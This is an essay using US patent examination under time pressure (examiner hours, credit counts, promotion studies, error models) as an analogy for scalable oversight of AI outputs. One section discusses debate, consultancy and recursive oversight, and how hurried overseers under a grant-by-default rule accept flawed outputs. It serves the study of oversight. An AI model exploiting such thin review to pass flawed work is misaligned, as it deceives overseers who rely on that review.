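# What time-limited patent examination teaches about overseeing AI outputs

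## How patents are examined and what scalable oversight means

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of filing. In the United States, an applicant gets a patent only after an official called a patent examiner checks the application against the law. The US Patent and Trademark Office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An examiner has about 20 hours for each application. The applicant knows the invention far better than the examiner does and can try again after a refusal.

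People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety face a similar problem, because AI systems produce code, proofs and research that the people responsible for them cannot fully check. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let those people judge such work reliably anyway. Patent examination is a much older case of hurried expert review, with decades of records.

### From filing to grant

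A patent application consists mainly of a specification and claims. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that set the limits of the right the applicant wants, and examiners focus on them. *The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a patent office training course, gives two made-up examples. Claim 1 covers a vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top and a seat, and claim 2 adds a heated steering wheel. Examiners give such words their broadest reasonable meaning, so claim 1 covers much more than cars. That breadth would make the patent more valuable because it would cover more products, but also easier to defeat because it would cover more of what already exists.

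Contractors classify each new application by technology. The classification determines which of nine technology centers receives the application, and then which art unit, a group of examiners who specialize in one technology. Economists who compare examiners have usually treated the choice of examiner within an art unit as close to random, which would mean that strict and lenient examiners see similar applications. That assumption is less secure since October 2020, when, according to GAO, an algorithm began matching the classification symbols on an application to examiners' past work. The algorithm also uses factors such as the application's age.

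The examiner reads the specification, works out what the claims cover and searches for prior art, which is everything already public in any language or form, including earlier patents, papers, theses, blogs and videos. The applicant lists some of it for the examiner in an information disclosure statement. The examiner then writes a first office action, a decision that gives reasons for each rejection. A junior examiner needs approval from a primary examiner, a senior examiner who may sign their own decisions.

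The applicant answers a rejection, usually with both arguments and amended claims. In the vehicle example, the applicant might add to claim 2 a feature that none of the examiner's documents shows. The examiner then reviews the claims again. If they all pass, the office sends a notice of allowance and issues the patent once the applicant pays the fee. If some still fail, the examiner issues a final office action.

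After a final rejection, the applicant can still file a reply, though the office restricts amendments at this stage, or appeal to a panel of three administrative patent judges and then to a court. The applicant can also pay a fee to file a request for continued examination, which reopens the same application but cannot be used to switch to a different invention. Another option is a continuation, a new application with new claims that keeps the text and filing date of the earlier one.

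### The four legal tests

Every patent claim must pass four tests: eligible subject matter, clear disclosure, novelty and nonobviousness. To be eligible, the invention must be a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. Laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas do not qualify. Clear disclosure requires that the specification teach a skilled person to make and use the invention, and that the claims be definite. An examiner can apply these two tests largely from the application itself. Novelty and nonobviousness require evidence from outside the application, and failing them is by far the most common reason for rejection, according to USPTO's *Rejection of Claims* (2015), part of the manual that examiners follow.

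To test novelty, the examiner compares the claim with one earlier source at a time. The claim fails if any single source describes every element. In Smith's example, the examiner finds a Conestoga wagon, a covered wagon used to haul freight in early America. Claim 1 fails because the wagon is a vehicle with four wheels, a cloth top and a seat.

Claim 2 survives that comparison because the wagon has no heated steering wheel. The examiner must now ask whether the difference would have been obvious, just before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Smith adds a second document, about an SUV with a heated steering wheel. The two documents together do not defeat the claim, because a wagon has neither a steering wheel nor electrical power, so a vehicle technician would have had no reason to combine them. But suppose the examiner had found a publication on a 1957 convertible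 with a cloth top. The technician would have had a good reason to fit the SUV's wheel to that car, to keep the driver's hands warm, and claim 2 would fail. The result for the same claim and the same SUV document therefore depends on whether the search finds the convertible.

The office allots hours per application, not per test, but the steps of the obviousness test suggest why it takes most of them. Under USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), the examiner has to establish what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. The examiner then weighs evidence such as commercial success or the failure of others. Relevant documents may come from another field, and the examiner may also have to combine them. Fifty documents require 50 comparisons under the novelty test, but they form 1,225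 possible pairs, before counting combinations of three. No examiner tries them all, so much of the skill is in guessing which few are worth checking.

An examiner who finds the parts of an invention in earlier products must also show why combining them would have been obvious. Hans Oetiker applied for a patent on a metal hose clamp with a hook that held it together before tightening. The examiner combined Oetiker's own earlier clamp with a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothing, reasoning that garments commonly use hooks. In *In Re Hans Oetiker* (Newman, 1992), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, rejected this reasoning. Nobody had shown that someone trying to fasten a hose clamp would look at garment fasteners, and the examiner had reconstructed the invention with hindsight. The Supreme Court relaxed the law in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). Examiners may now draw on common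 sense and need not find a document that suggests the combination, but they must still explain, with evidence, why it would have been obvious.

### The duty to grant

Newman's opinion also sets out the rule on which much of the patent evidence depends. The examiner must first present a case, from the prior art or on any other ground, that the claim is unpatentable. If the examiner cannot, the applicant is entitled to the patent without proving anything more. Once the examiner has presented such a case, the applicant must answer with evidence or argument, and the examiner then decides on the whole record.

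At that later stage the standard is the balance of the evidence. Under the USPTO's manual, an examiner should reject a claim that is more likely than not unpatentable. Judge Plager, who agreed with Newman in a separate opinion, wrote that the applicant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Smith instead teaches that the evidence for patentability must be the more convincing, so the applicant would lose in that case. Plager's version fits the manual better. The disagreement matters only in close cases, whereas the first burden applies to every application.

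An examiner who suspects that an invention is old, but runs out of time before finding a document to prove it, has to allow the claim. An incomplete search therefore tends to produce false grants (accepting something that fails the standard) more than false rejections (refusing something that meets it). Time pressure could still cause false rejections, since a hurried examiner can misread a document or combine two carelessly, but economists who followed examiners through promotions have found that grants rise as hours fall. Under the manual, examiners should not allow an application until they have raised and resolved the issues that bear on patentability, but they get no extra hours to do this.

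### Hours and counts

GAO puts the average examination time at 20 hours per application. It reports in one place that about half of that time goes to searching and in another that about 40 percent does, which works out to roughly eight to ten hours. Examiners had more than 12 million US patents to search in 2024, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015, in addition to foreign patents and scientific literature. In most of the focus groups GAO held with nearly 50 examiners, participants said they often do not complete a thorough search.

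The hours an examiner gets for an application depend on the technology and the examiner's seniority. The most senior examiners, who can sign their own decisions, get the least time. In GAO's example, one examiner gets 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures and 27.7 for one on satellite communication, while a junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the lures. Each technology has a base figure, from about 19 to about 35 hours according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), and the office divides it by a factor for the examiner's grade. The factor is 0.55 at the bottom, 1.0 in the middle and, since the rules for fiscal year 2026, 1.45 at the top. Dividing 16.6 by 0.55 gives the junior examiner's 30.2 hours. The 16.6 hours are below the 19-hour minimum, so the two sets of figures probably come from different schedules, and the ratios between grades are safer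 to rely on than the hours. Under the earlier top factor of 1.35, the most senior examiners would have had about 12.3 hours for the fishing lures.

Examiners get extra time for some applications, such as an hour for an interview with the applicant or for a disclosure statement with at least 50 references. In 2019 the office increased the time it allots by about 9 percent on average.

The office measures an examiner's output in counts, and each application is worth 2. *Examination Time and the Production System* (Faile, 2016) gives the split: 1.25 for the first office action, 0.25 for a final rejection and nothing for a second non-final action. An examiner who allows the application without a final rejection gets the remaining 0.75 at that point, and one who has issued a final rejection gets 0.5 when the case closes. At 20 hours per application, the first action represents 12.5 hours of work,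 a final rejection 2.5 and the close of the case after that rejection 5.

Examiners therefore receive most of the credit before the applicant has replied. This encourages a careful first look but leaves little credit for later work, however much new material the applicant sends. An examiner who realizes after the first action that the search went in the wrong direction, and wants to start again with better prior art, may have to write the new action for no credit. Examiners also earn less credit for reopened applications. When the office redesigned the system around 2010, it cut the credit from 2 counts to 1.75 for a first request for continued examination and 1.5 for each later one.

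Counts directly affect an examiner's job rating. The office converts them into hours and divides by the examiner's actual examining hours, so 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining comes to 105 percent. Since the start of fiscal year 2026, USPTO has required 100 percent for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95, and it treats anything below 90 as unacceptable. Output and quality now each make up 40 percent of the overall rating, but examiners told GAO that they can earn bonuses for output and timeliness and not for quality.

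### Scalable oversight and its main proposals

In AI safety, the overseer is the person or system that must judge an output with limited time or skill. Scalable oversight covers methods for reliably judging AI outputs that are too difficult or too numerous for an overseer to check directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe this as a training problem. Developers reward an AI system for outputs that an overseer approves, so a false acceptance teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

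In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and an overseer judges the exchange. Researchers hope that a capable opponent will point out flaws the overseer would have missed. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for its answer unopposed before the overseer. Ordinary patent examination looks much like consultancy because only the applicant gets to argue, although outsiders may send the examiner relevant documents for a limited period.

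Recursive oversight splits a judgement into parts or layers, and assisted overseers check each one. Someone who could not assess a long piece of research as a whole might manage it one step at a time, with help from AI systems that other overseers have checked. But Elasky and colleagues cite experiments with games in which this kind of nested oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

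In AI-assisted review, a human makes the decision and uses AI for search, critique or drafting. Critiques written by AI models have helped people find flaws in summaries and in code, though the critiques sometimes include problems that do not exist.

Some safety researchers think the more important case for scalable oversight is one where a human could judge any single action after a long enough investigation, but there are too many actions to investigate. Much writing on the subject starts instead from an AI system whose work no human could understand. If an AI system submits a bug fix, for example, a reviewer who studied the surrounding code, the tests and the full record of the system's work could probably tell whether the change was sound or introduced a vulnerability, but nobody will pay for that on every change. On this view, part of the problem of oversight is getting more accuracy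 from the limited overseer hours available for each action. For extremely subtle actions, a check that would use up the whole project's budget is as impractical as one that no human could do.

Examiners can be short of both ability and time. GAO estimated from a 2016 survey that only 42 percent of them always or often got applications in areas where they already knew the prior art from their education or earlier work. Examiners in some of the recent focus groups also thought that with more time they could find prior art closer to the invention. The patent office sets and records examiners' hours, so the patent evidence is better on time than on ability.

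| Patent examination | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| Applicant | AI system |
| Examiner | Overseer |
| Claim | Output |
| Prior art | Evidence for judging the output |
| Grant | Acceptance |

The last row reflects a choice of default. Under US law, a patent is granted if the examiner finds nothing wrong with the application. A developer could instead reject any output that the AI system has not supported well enough. The patent evidence on missed prior art applies most directly to overseers who accept any output in which they find no fault.

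## What happens when examiners get less time

An examiner who must grant a patent unless the search finds a reason to reject it will grant more bad patents when there is less time to search. A simple calculation shows how quickly these errors add up.

### A model of one-sided error

Suppose that a share v of applications is invalid, and that an examiner working on an invalid one finds the flaw at a constant rate k per hour. The chance of finding the flaw within t hours is then 1 − exp(−kt), and the chance of missing it is exp(−kt). Suppose also that the examiner never rejects a valid application. The office then grants all the valid applications plus the invalid ones whose flaws the examiner missed, so the invalid share of grants is:

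v·exp(−kt) / (v·exp(−kt) + 1 − v)

With v = 0.4 and k = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, 400 of 1,000 applications are invalid. An examiner with 20 hours per application misses the flaw in 54 of the invalid ones and grants 654 patents, about 8 percent of them invalid. With 10 hours, the examiner misses 147 and grants 747, about 20 percent of them invalid. Halving the time raises the grant rate by nine percentage points but more than doubles the share of patents that are invalid, because all 93 extra patents are invalid. Additional hours also help less and less. Going from 10 hours to 20 catches 93 more invalid applications, while going from 20 to 30 catches only 34 more.

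If the default were reversed, the examiner would refuse every application unless the search proved it valid. Assuming the examiner found that proof at the same rate, the office would grant no invalid patents, but it would wrongly refuse 81 of the 600 valid applications at 20 hours and 221 at 10 hours. The shortage of time would do as much damage as before, but to good applicants. The equal rate is an optimistic assumption, because no single document can prove that an invention is new in the way that one old document can prove it isn't.

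Real examiners sometimes reject valid applications, and a hurried one might wrongly reject some applications and wrongly grant others. The most detailed evidence comes from two law professors, Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). They expected time pressure to push examiners mainly toward granting. An allowance needs essentially no justification, so it takes less time to write than even a vague rejection. A weak first rejection also seldom ends the case, because the applicant replies and the examiner has to spend more time on it.

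### Following examiners through promotions

Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of examination time using the rule that senior examiners get fewer hours for the same work. Each step up the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS), cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 has about half the original time. Comparing busy examiners with less busy ones would have proved little, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

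They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, and matched them to staff rosters obtained from the office through freedom of information requests. Their main analysis covers 1.16 million decisions by about 9,000 examiners. It compares each examiner's grant rate across grades, after adjusting for yearly changes in the office's overall grant rate. The table shows the hours examiners get for one of the simplest technologies and one of the most complex, and the rise in an examiner's grant rate since GS-7.

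| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise after allowing for experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
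| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68 percent of the applications in the data, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. The rise also appeared in all 37 technology groups that Frakes and Wasserman examined separately, although in a few the grant rate dipped after the first promotion before it climbed.

The examiners' rejections changed too, most clearly those for obviousness, which take the most time to prepare. Frakes and Wasserman noted which types of rejection each application received and calculated what share of these were for obviousness. That share averaged 45 percent and fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections for lack of novelty, unclear disclosure or ineligible subject matter leveled out but did not decline. The data show whether an examiner raised obviousness, but not how many claims the rejection covered or how hard it was to overcome.

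The evidence on searching is weaker. On average, examiners contributed 55 percent of the prior art listed on granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points over the same promotions, but by only 2 points after adjusting for experience. This share is a rough measure of effort because it also falls when applicants submit longer lists, and it excludes every application that failed.

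### Rival explanations

Examiners gain experience as they are promoted, so the pattern might come from experience rather than from having less time per application. The two are hard to separate because an examiner's years of service always equal the current year minus the year of joining, so no analysis can estimate a separate effect for each of the three. Frakes and Wasserman got around this by grouping experience into two-year blocks, which assumes that an examiner's second and third years, for instance, have the same effect. Under this assumption, grant rates rise by 7 to 8 points over the first few years of service and then fall, until examiners with 14 or more years grant no more than beginners do. Accounting for experience cuts the promotion effect from 18.6 points to 10.3.

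The lower figure looks safer for the early grades. Only 16 percent of examiners who have been at GS-7 stay there for more than a year, so examiners tend to get their first promotions while they are learning fastest. From GS-12 upward, examiners often spend several years in one grade, so the two effects are easier to tell apart. Between GS-12 and GS-14, the grant rate rises by 5.4 percentage points while hours fall by about a quarter.

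The timing of the changes also suggests that experience isn't the whole explanation. Grant rates jump when examiners are promoted, then eventually drift down while they stay in the same grade. After nine or more years at GS-14, examiners' grant rates are over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Pay does not explain the jumps either. Examiners keep getting raises within a grade, with no cut in the hours allotted per application, and their grant rates do not keep rising.

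Another possibility is that the office promotes lenient examiners. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record removes any fixed differences in leniency between them. This would not rule out the office promoting examiners just as they became more lenient. But grant rates were not rising in the years before promotion, and the examiners promoted fastest had lower underlying grant rates than those promoted slowly.

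The grades also contain different examiners, because most examiners in the data did not pass through all of them. When Frakes and Wasserman kept only those who rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the rise was 10.4 points even without adjusting for experience, which again favors the lower end of the range. Wasserman later reported a result that favors the upper end. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, a set of written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman said that five more years of data gave a rise of about 19 points after adjusting for experience.

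Weaker supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. Examiners gain the right to sign some of their own decisions partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14, so they might grant more because nobody checks those decisions. Grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision do not change, but supervisors may informally relax as an examiner becomes more senior. Frakes and Wasserman reply that a shirking examiner would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. This is not fully convincing, since these rejections are laborious and someone avoiding work would probably cut the most laborious part first. Their better reply is that grant rates fall again after each promotion. For supervision to explain that, supervisors would have to relax suddenly and then slowly tighten again.

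Senior examiners do not seem to have been given better applications. In the period studied, supervisors usually assigned work within an art unit without judging its merits. Wasserman told the Senate that Cesare Righi and Timothy Simcoe had found that examiners specialized within art units, but had found little evidence that stronger applications were steered to particular examiners. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two things that an examiner cannot influence, whether the applicant was a large organization and whether it had already filed in Europe and Japan. Neither changed much as examiners were promoted, and both were nearly constant from GS-11 onward.

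### How the extra patents would fare abroad

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents just because they are quicker to recognize good applications, in which case the higher grant rate would do no harm. They used 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office and the Japan Patent Office, which spend considerably more on each application and apply broadly similar standards. On average, 44 percent of these patents were allowed at both offices. Patents granted at GS-14 were 7 points less likely to be allowed at both than patents granted at GS-7. The 7-point difference controls for experience, so it should be compared with the 10-point rise in grants, not the 19-point one.

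Nobody can identify the extra patents individually, but the averages allow a rough estimate of how many would succeed abroad. The estimate assumes that a GS-7 examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications, that half of those 60 would succeed at both foreign offices, and that the inventions filed abroad are typical of the rest. The first two figures fit the overall averages, a 68 percent grant rate and a 44 percent success rate abroad, because most decisions in the data come from higher grades. At GS-7, 30 of the 60 patents pass both offices. At GS-14, the examiner grants 70 and 43 percent of them pass, which is again about 30, so the ten extra patents add no successes. The same method applied to each office separately suggests that about two of the ten would pass in Europe and about three in Japan.

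The margin of error is wide. The 7-point fall could plausibly be as small as 3 points. About three of the ten extra patents would then pass both offices, still well below the five in ten assumed for ordinary GS-7 patents. A fall much larger than 7 points would push the estimate below zero, which is impossible if the extra patents are the only change. But hurried examiners might also allow overly broad claims on some inventions that would have been patented anyway, which would lower the success rate without adding any patents.

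A refusal abroad does not prove that a US patent is invalid. Legal standards differ in places, and applicants sometimes drop a foreign application for commercial reasons. These problems make the 44 percent a poor estimate of how many US patents are valid, but they matter less when comparing examiner grades, since they should affect patents from junior and senior examiners about equally.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

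*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) repeated the analysis for medicines, using examiners' exact promotion dates. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first and later seeks secondary patents on features such as the dosage or a slow-release form. Secondary patents can delay cheaper generic versions. They should also take longer to examine than patents on active ingredients, because examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and clearer rules for judging new compounds.

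The data covered 2,678 secondary patents and 624 active-ingredient patents on approved drugs, all with a matching European application. The European office allowed the matching applications for 84 percent of the secondary patents and 92 percent of the active-ingredient patents. For secondary patents, the matching applications were about 10 percentage points less likely to be allowed if the U.S. examiner was a GS-14, with less than 18 hours for each application, than if the examiner was a GS-11, with nearly 25. In the year after an average promotion, the European allowance rate was 8.7 points lower than in the year before. The quarterly rate was flat before the promotion, stayed more than 10 points lower for about six months afterward, and then returned to its earlier level.

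This recovery is a little hard to explain by time, since the hours stay short. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners keep improving with practice and that each promotion interrupts the improvement. They also consider that examiners may slack off for a while after a promotion to celebrate. Active-ingredient patents offer some evidence against this second explanation, because a celebrating examiner should neglect those too, and their success rate did not drop. But there are too few of them to settle the matter, and the difference between the two kinds of patent is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

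A change in February 2010 offers a test that does not involve promotions. The office gave every examiner two more hours per application, an increase of about 12 percent. Over the next two years, the European success rate for secondary drug patents was 9.1 percentage points higher than in the two years before, with no similar rise for active ingredients. The direction supports the time explanation, but the size is hard to believe because Frakes and Wasserman estimate from the differences between grades that a 10-point gain would take 50 percent more time. The 2010 comparison has no control group and uses only about a fifth of the drug patents. The office also changed examiners' credits and performance reviews that year, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase.

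### Rushing before deadlines

The office checks examiners' output every two weeks and again at the end of each quarter. Examiners may average their hours over many applications, so time saved on an easy one can go to a hard one, but time gets very short as a deadline approaches. Frakes and Wasserman studied this deadline effect in *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2018). Wasserman told the Senate that examiners under deadline pressure often make quick, poor rejections in the early rounds and have to make up for them later. The application then stays at the office longer and goes through more rounds.

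This differs from what the simple model predicts and from what Frakes and Wasserman expected in 2017, when they argued that a weak rejection would only take up more of the examiner's time later. The credit system is probably the reason, because examiners get most of their credit with the first office action. A rejection at that stage doesn't commit the examiner to anything, and it lets them meet the current target while leaving the real work for a later period.

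Time pressure can therefore cause false rejections early in a case and false grants at the end. The applicant can respond to a false rejection, though this adds delay and a lawyer's fee, but nobody in the examination has a reason to contest a false grant. Time pressure may even waste examiners' time overall. Using promotions again, Wasserman estimated that doubling the hours would cut 0.56 rounds of review per application, although some of the remaining rounds might become more complicated.

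### Weak applications that examiners recognize

This suggests that examiners grant bad patents because they run out of time to find the flaws. Zhen Lei and Brian Wright disagree, at least in part. In *Why Weak Patents?* (2017), they also used European decisions to identify weak US patents, and concluded that American examiners often recognize a weak application but grant it anyway because the rules favor applicants.

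The two accounts are compatible. An examiner can suspect that an invention is obvious long before being able to prove it, and the law requires proof. In the hose clamp case, the examiner had found both parts of the invention but still lost for lack of a reason to combine them. More hours would help an examiner turn a suspicion into a rejection that holds up. But they would not help if the applicant can keep amending and refiling until the examiner gives in, and applicants can pay to continue even after a "final" rejection.

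To include this in the model, suppose that when an examiner finds a flaw, the rejection holds only 80 percent of the time. With the earlier values, the invalid share of grants is about 25 percent at 10 hours and 17 percent at 20. With unlimited time it is still 12 percent, because a fifth of the invalid applications are granted even though the examiner knows their flaws. Extra time would bring the share closer to 12 percent, but getting below that would require a change in the rules.

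Frakes and Wasserman's figures are consistent with such a floor, even a high one. On the estimate above, about half of the patents filed in all three places would fail at one or both of the foreign offices even with GS-7 hours. Some of those failures have nothing to do with validity. Still, the study measures how much worse decisions become when hours shrink, and it cannot show that short hours cause most bad patents. Applied to AI oversight, Lei and Wright's point is that a reviewer who notices a problem also needs to be able to act on it without first building a complete case.

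### More time in 2019, less since 2025

Examiners across the whole office got about 9 percent more time from 2019, and noncompliant office actions, meaning those that fail to apply the law correctly, reportedly fell by 27 percent afterward. In the simple model, raising the time from 20 hours to 21.8 would reduce the number of missed flaws by about 16 percent, so a real improvement is plausible. But noncompliant actions include unjustified rejections as well as missed flaws, and the office made other changes at around the same time. It introduced the new system for matching applications to examiners in October 2020, and it gave quality more weight in performance reviews in fiscal year 2021. GAO found in 2025 that the office had not evaluated whether the new reviews improved quality and had generally not assessed its quality initiatives effectively. Without a comparison group, nobody can say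 how much of the 27 percent fall came from the extra time.

In October 2025 the office raised its output requirement from 95 percent of an examiner's goal to 100 percent. An examiner who had barely met the old requirement now has 5 percent less time for each application. For the most senior examiners, whose hours the office also cut by raising their grade factor, the loss is about 12 percent, which more than cancels the 2019 increase. Examiners who already produced more than their full goal lose no time from the higher requirement itself.

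Wasserman's updated figures imply that doubling examiners' hours would lower the grant rate by about 19 percentage points. If the same relationship holds for small changes, cutting every examiner's time by 5 percent would raise the grant rate by roughly one or two points. Wasserman says the office disposes of about 430,000 applications a year, so this would mean roughly 6,000 extra patents. The true number should be lower, since the new threshold does not affect every examiner.

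The office wanted the extra output to reduce its backlog, which reached about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reviewed the effort. The office aimed to get the backlog below 599,000, a level last seen in 2020, but gave no target date. It also cut examiners' training and expanded their use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025.

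The backlog can shrink while the wait grows because the backlog counts only applications that have not yet had a first decision. Examiners under pressure to produce have good reason to concentrate on first decisions, which earn the most credit. If they rush some of those decisions, the applications will come back for more rounds. GAO's figures fit this explanation but do not establish it, and the loss of examiners could also lengthen the wait.

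GAO's main concern is this loss of examiners. In fiscal year 2020, 2.9 percent of them left. By fiscal year 2025 the share had risen to 7.6 percent, and it was no lower in the 12 months to August 2026. GAO concluded that unless fewer examiners leave, the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031, even with each examiner doing more. The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that the higher targets might not be sustainable and could keep driving people out. GAO also heard that heavier workloads and less training could reduce examination quality.

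Losing experienced examiners could raise or lower patent quality. Frakes and Wasserman argued that their results cast doubt on the common belief that retaining examiners is vital to quality, since senior examiners grant more often. A junior replacement gets more hours for the same application and, on their figures, would probably reject more often. But they also found that examiners who stay in one grade become stricter over the years, apparently because they get better at building a rejection. An office that loses experienced examiners and also trains new ones less loses some of that skill, and it has fewer hours in total for the same applications.

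The office itself is more optimistic. In April, USPTO (2026) announced that first actions had outnumbered new applications so far that fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade, and said it was reducing the backlog "while improving quality". The warnings GAO collected are opinions, some from people with a stake in examiners' workloads, and they do not show that quality has fallen. The office's internal reviews may not settle the question either. GAO found in 2025 that supervisors do not have to check a random sample of an examiner's work and can leave some of the errors they find out of the evaluation. An examiner can get a passing score for quality even when every piece of work the supervisor checked contains an error.

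## How many patents are wrongly granted and what more review would be worth

The promotion studies show how much worse examiners' decisions become when they have less time. To decide how many more hours are worth paying for, the patent office would also need to know how many bad patents it grants and how much harm they do. There are no reliable figures for either, and the two best-known calculations of what extra examination is worth reach opposite conclusions.

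### Why nobody knows the error rate

A patent that fails in court is not always one that the examiner should have refused. Proving a patent valid would require a search of everything ever published or sold. Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) points out that much of the most relevant prior art consists of sales or uses by other companies, which no searchable database records. Courts also change the legal standards after patents are granted. According to *The Complicated Relationship of Patent Examination and Invalidation* (2020), some court rulings correct an examiner's mistake, while others settle for the first time questions that examination is structurally unsuited to answer.

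As recently as 2015, Frakes and Wasserman wrote in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* that earlier research offered little or no compelling evidence that the patent office granted too many patents, although nearly everyone believed it did.

The most quoted figure is the share of challenged patents that courts find invalid. It was about 40 percent in a study of federal courts cited by GAO, and Lemley gives 46 percent for an earlier set of final judgments. These patents are a small and unusual group. Lemley estimated that at most 2 percent of patents ever lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 1 in 500 go to trial. The patent office argues that weak patents are overrepresented in court, because accused companies tend to buy licenses to strong patents and fight weak ones. Lemley mentions the opposite possibility, that the weakest patents are underrepresented because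 their owners won't spend money enforcing them.

If 40 percent of the patents that reach a court ruling are found invalid, the share of all patents that are invalid would be 18 percent if invalid patents are three times as likely as valid ones to reach a ruling, and 67 percent if valid patents are three times as likely. Courts also require a challenger to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than an examiner must meet to refuse a patent, so they uphold some patents that the office should have refused.

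The failure rates in the foreign comparisons described earlier range from 8 percent, for active-ingredient patents at the European office alone, to 56 percent, for patents that had to pass in both Europe and Japan. Much of this spread comes from the method. An application reviewed by two offices can fail at either one, and a company with an approved drug has good reason to pursue its European patent to the end.

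The office could also have two examiners review the same application independently. In 2021, according to GAO, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended doing this with randomly selected applications. The overlap in what the two examiners catch could be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. In the model from the previous section, 400 of 1,000 applications are invalid and an examiner with 20 hours catches 346 of them. Two independent examiners would both catch about 299. Multiplying 346 by 346 and dividing by 299 gives about 400, the correct total. Repeat examination measures consistency well, but the estimate covers only flaws that an examiner might find. If another 100 applications were invalid because of old sales that no database records, both examiners would miss all of them and the estimate would stay at 400.

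The office's own audits are the most reassuring. Its reviewers check a random sample of about 12,000 office actions a year, roughly 1 percent, and in fiscal year 2023 they found that 84 percent complied with all four legal tests. These checks cover rejections as well as allowances, so the other 16 percent isn't an estimate of invalid patents. GAO also found that managers reopened and changed 41 reviews between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, in 39 cases from a failing result to a passing one. That is too few to matter much to the overall rate, since the office did some 40,000 reviews. The larger problem is that managers seldom recheck reviews that found nothing wrong, so if both the examiner and the reviewer miss an error, the office action is still counted as compliant.

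Economists can try to correct for selection by modeling the whole process. University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes one such model, which treats examination as a multi-round negotiation in which each side anticipates the other. The model uses about 55 million decisions on 20 million patent claims, including claims in applications that failed. It therefore doesn't rely on the few patents that reach court, but any error rate it produces depends on assumptions about what examiners and applicants want and know.

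The patent office could measure the share of wrongly granted patents directly and fairly cheaply. It could pick 200 granted patents at random and spend 1,000 hours reviewing each, which is closer to the effort that goes into a lawsuit. At about $97 an hour, roughly what a senior examiner costs, this would cost about $19 million. If 40 percent of the patents failed the review, the margin of error would be about plus or minus seven percentage points. Reviewers would still miss earlier sales of an invention that were never recorded, but the estimate wouldn't depend on guessing which patents end up in court.

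### False rejections and patents that are too broad

False rejections are even harder to count, because an applicant who gives up leaves no patent for a court to test. Applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by examiners who were short of time, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. This suggests that hurried examiners do not reject many more good applications, but the evidence is weak because applicants can often amend or refile instead of appealing.

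An examiner can also grant a patent that is too broad or too narrow. *Patent Examination Priorities* (Meurer, 2009) illustrates this with 100 imaginary applications. Meurer stresses that the numbers are conjecture, but they show how the different errors relate to each other.

| Correct outcome | Examiner refuses | Examiner grants a narrow patent | Examiner grants a broad patent |
|---|---|---|---|
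| No patent (30) | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Narrow patent (60) | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Broad patent (10) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The examiner grants 64 patents here. Ten cover inventions that deserved no patent, and another 15 are too broad. The error rate among granted patents is therefore 16 percent, or 39 percent if excess breadth counts as an error. Sixteen of the 36 refusals are also wrong.

### Lemley's argument for quick examination

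Law professor Mark Lemley accepted that the patent office grants many bad patents but argued that it should not spend much more to prevent them. Economists call ignorance rational when finding something out would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

Lemley's argument rests on the fact that owners enforce few patents. Around 2000, the patent office issued about 150,000 patents a year, and owners filed about 1,600 lawsuits a year over at most 2,000 patents. Lemley guessed that about 5 percent of patents ever earn a royalty or reach court. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees.

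Lemley thought the unused patents do little harm even when invalid. Investors know that a patent may be invalid and can discount its value. Competitors seldom change their plans because of a patent nobody has pointed out to them, and many avoid reading patents because knowing about one can increase the damages they would owe for infringing it.

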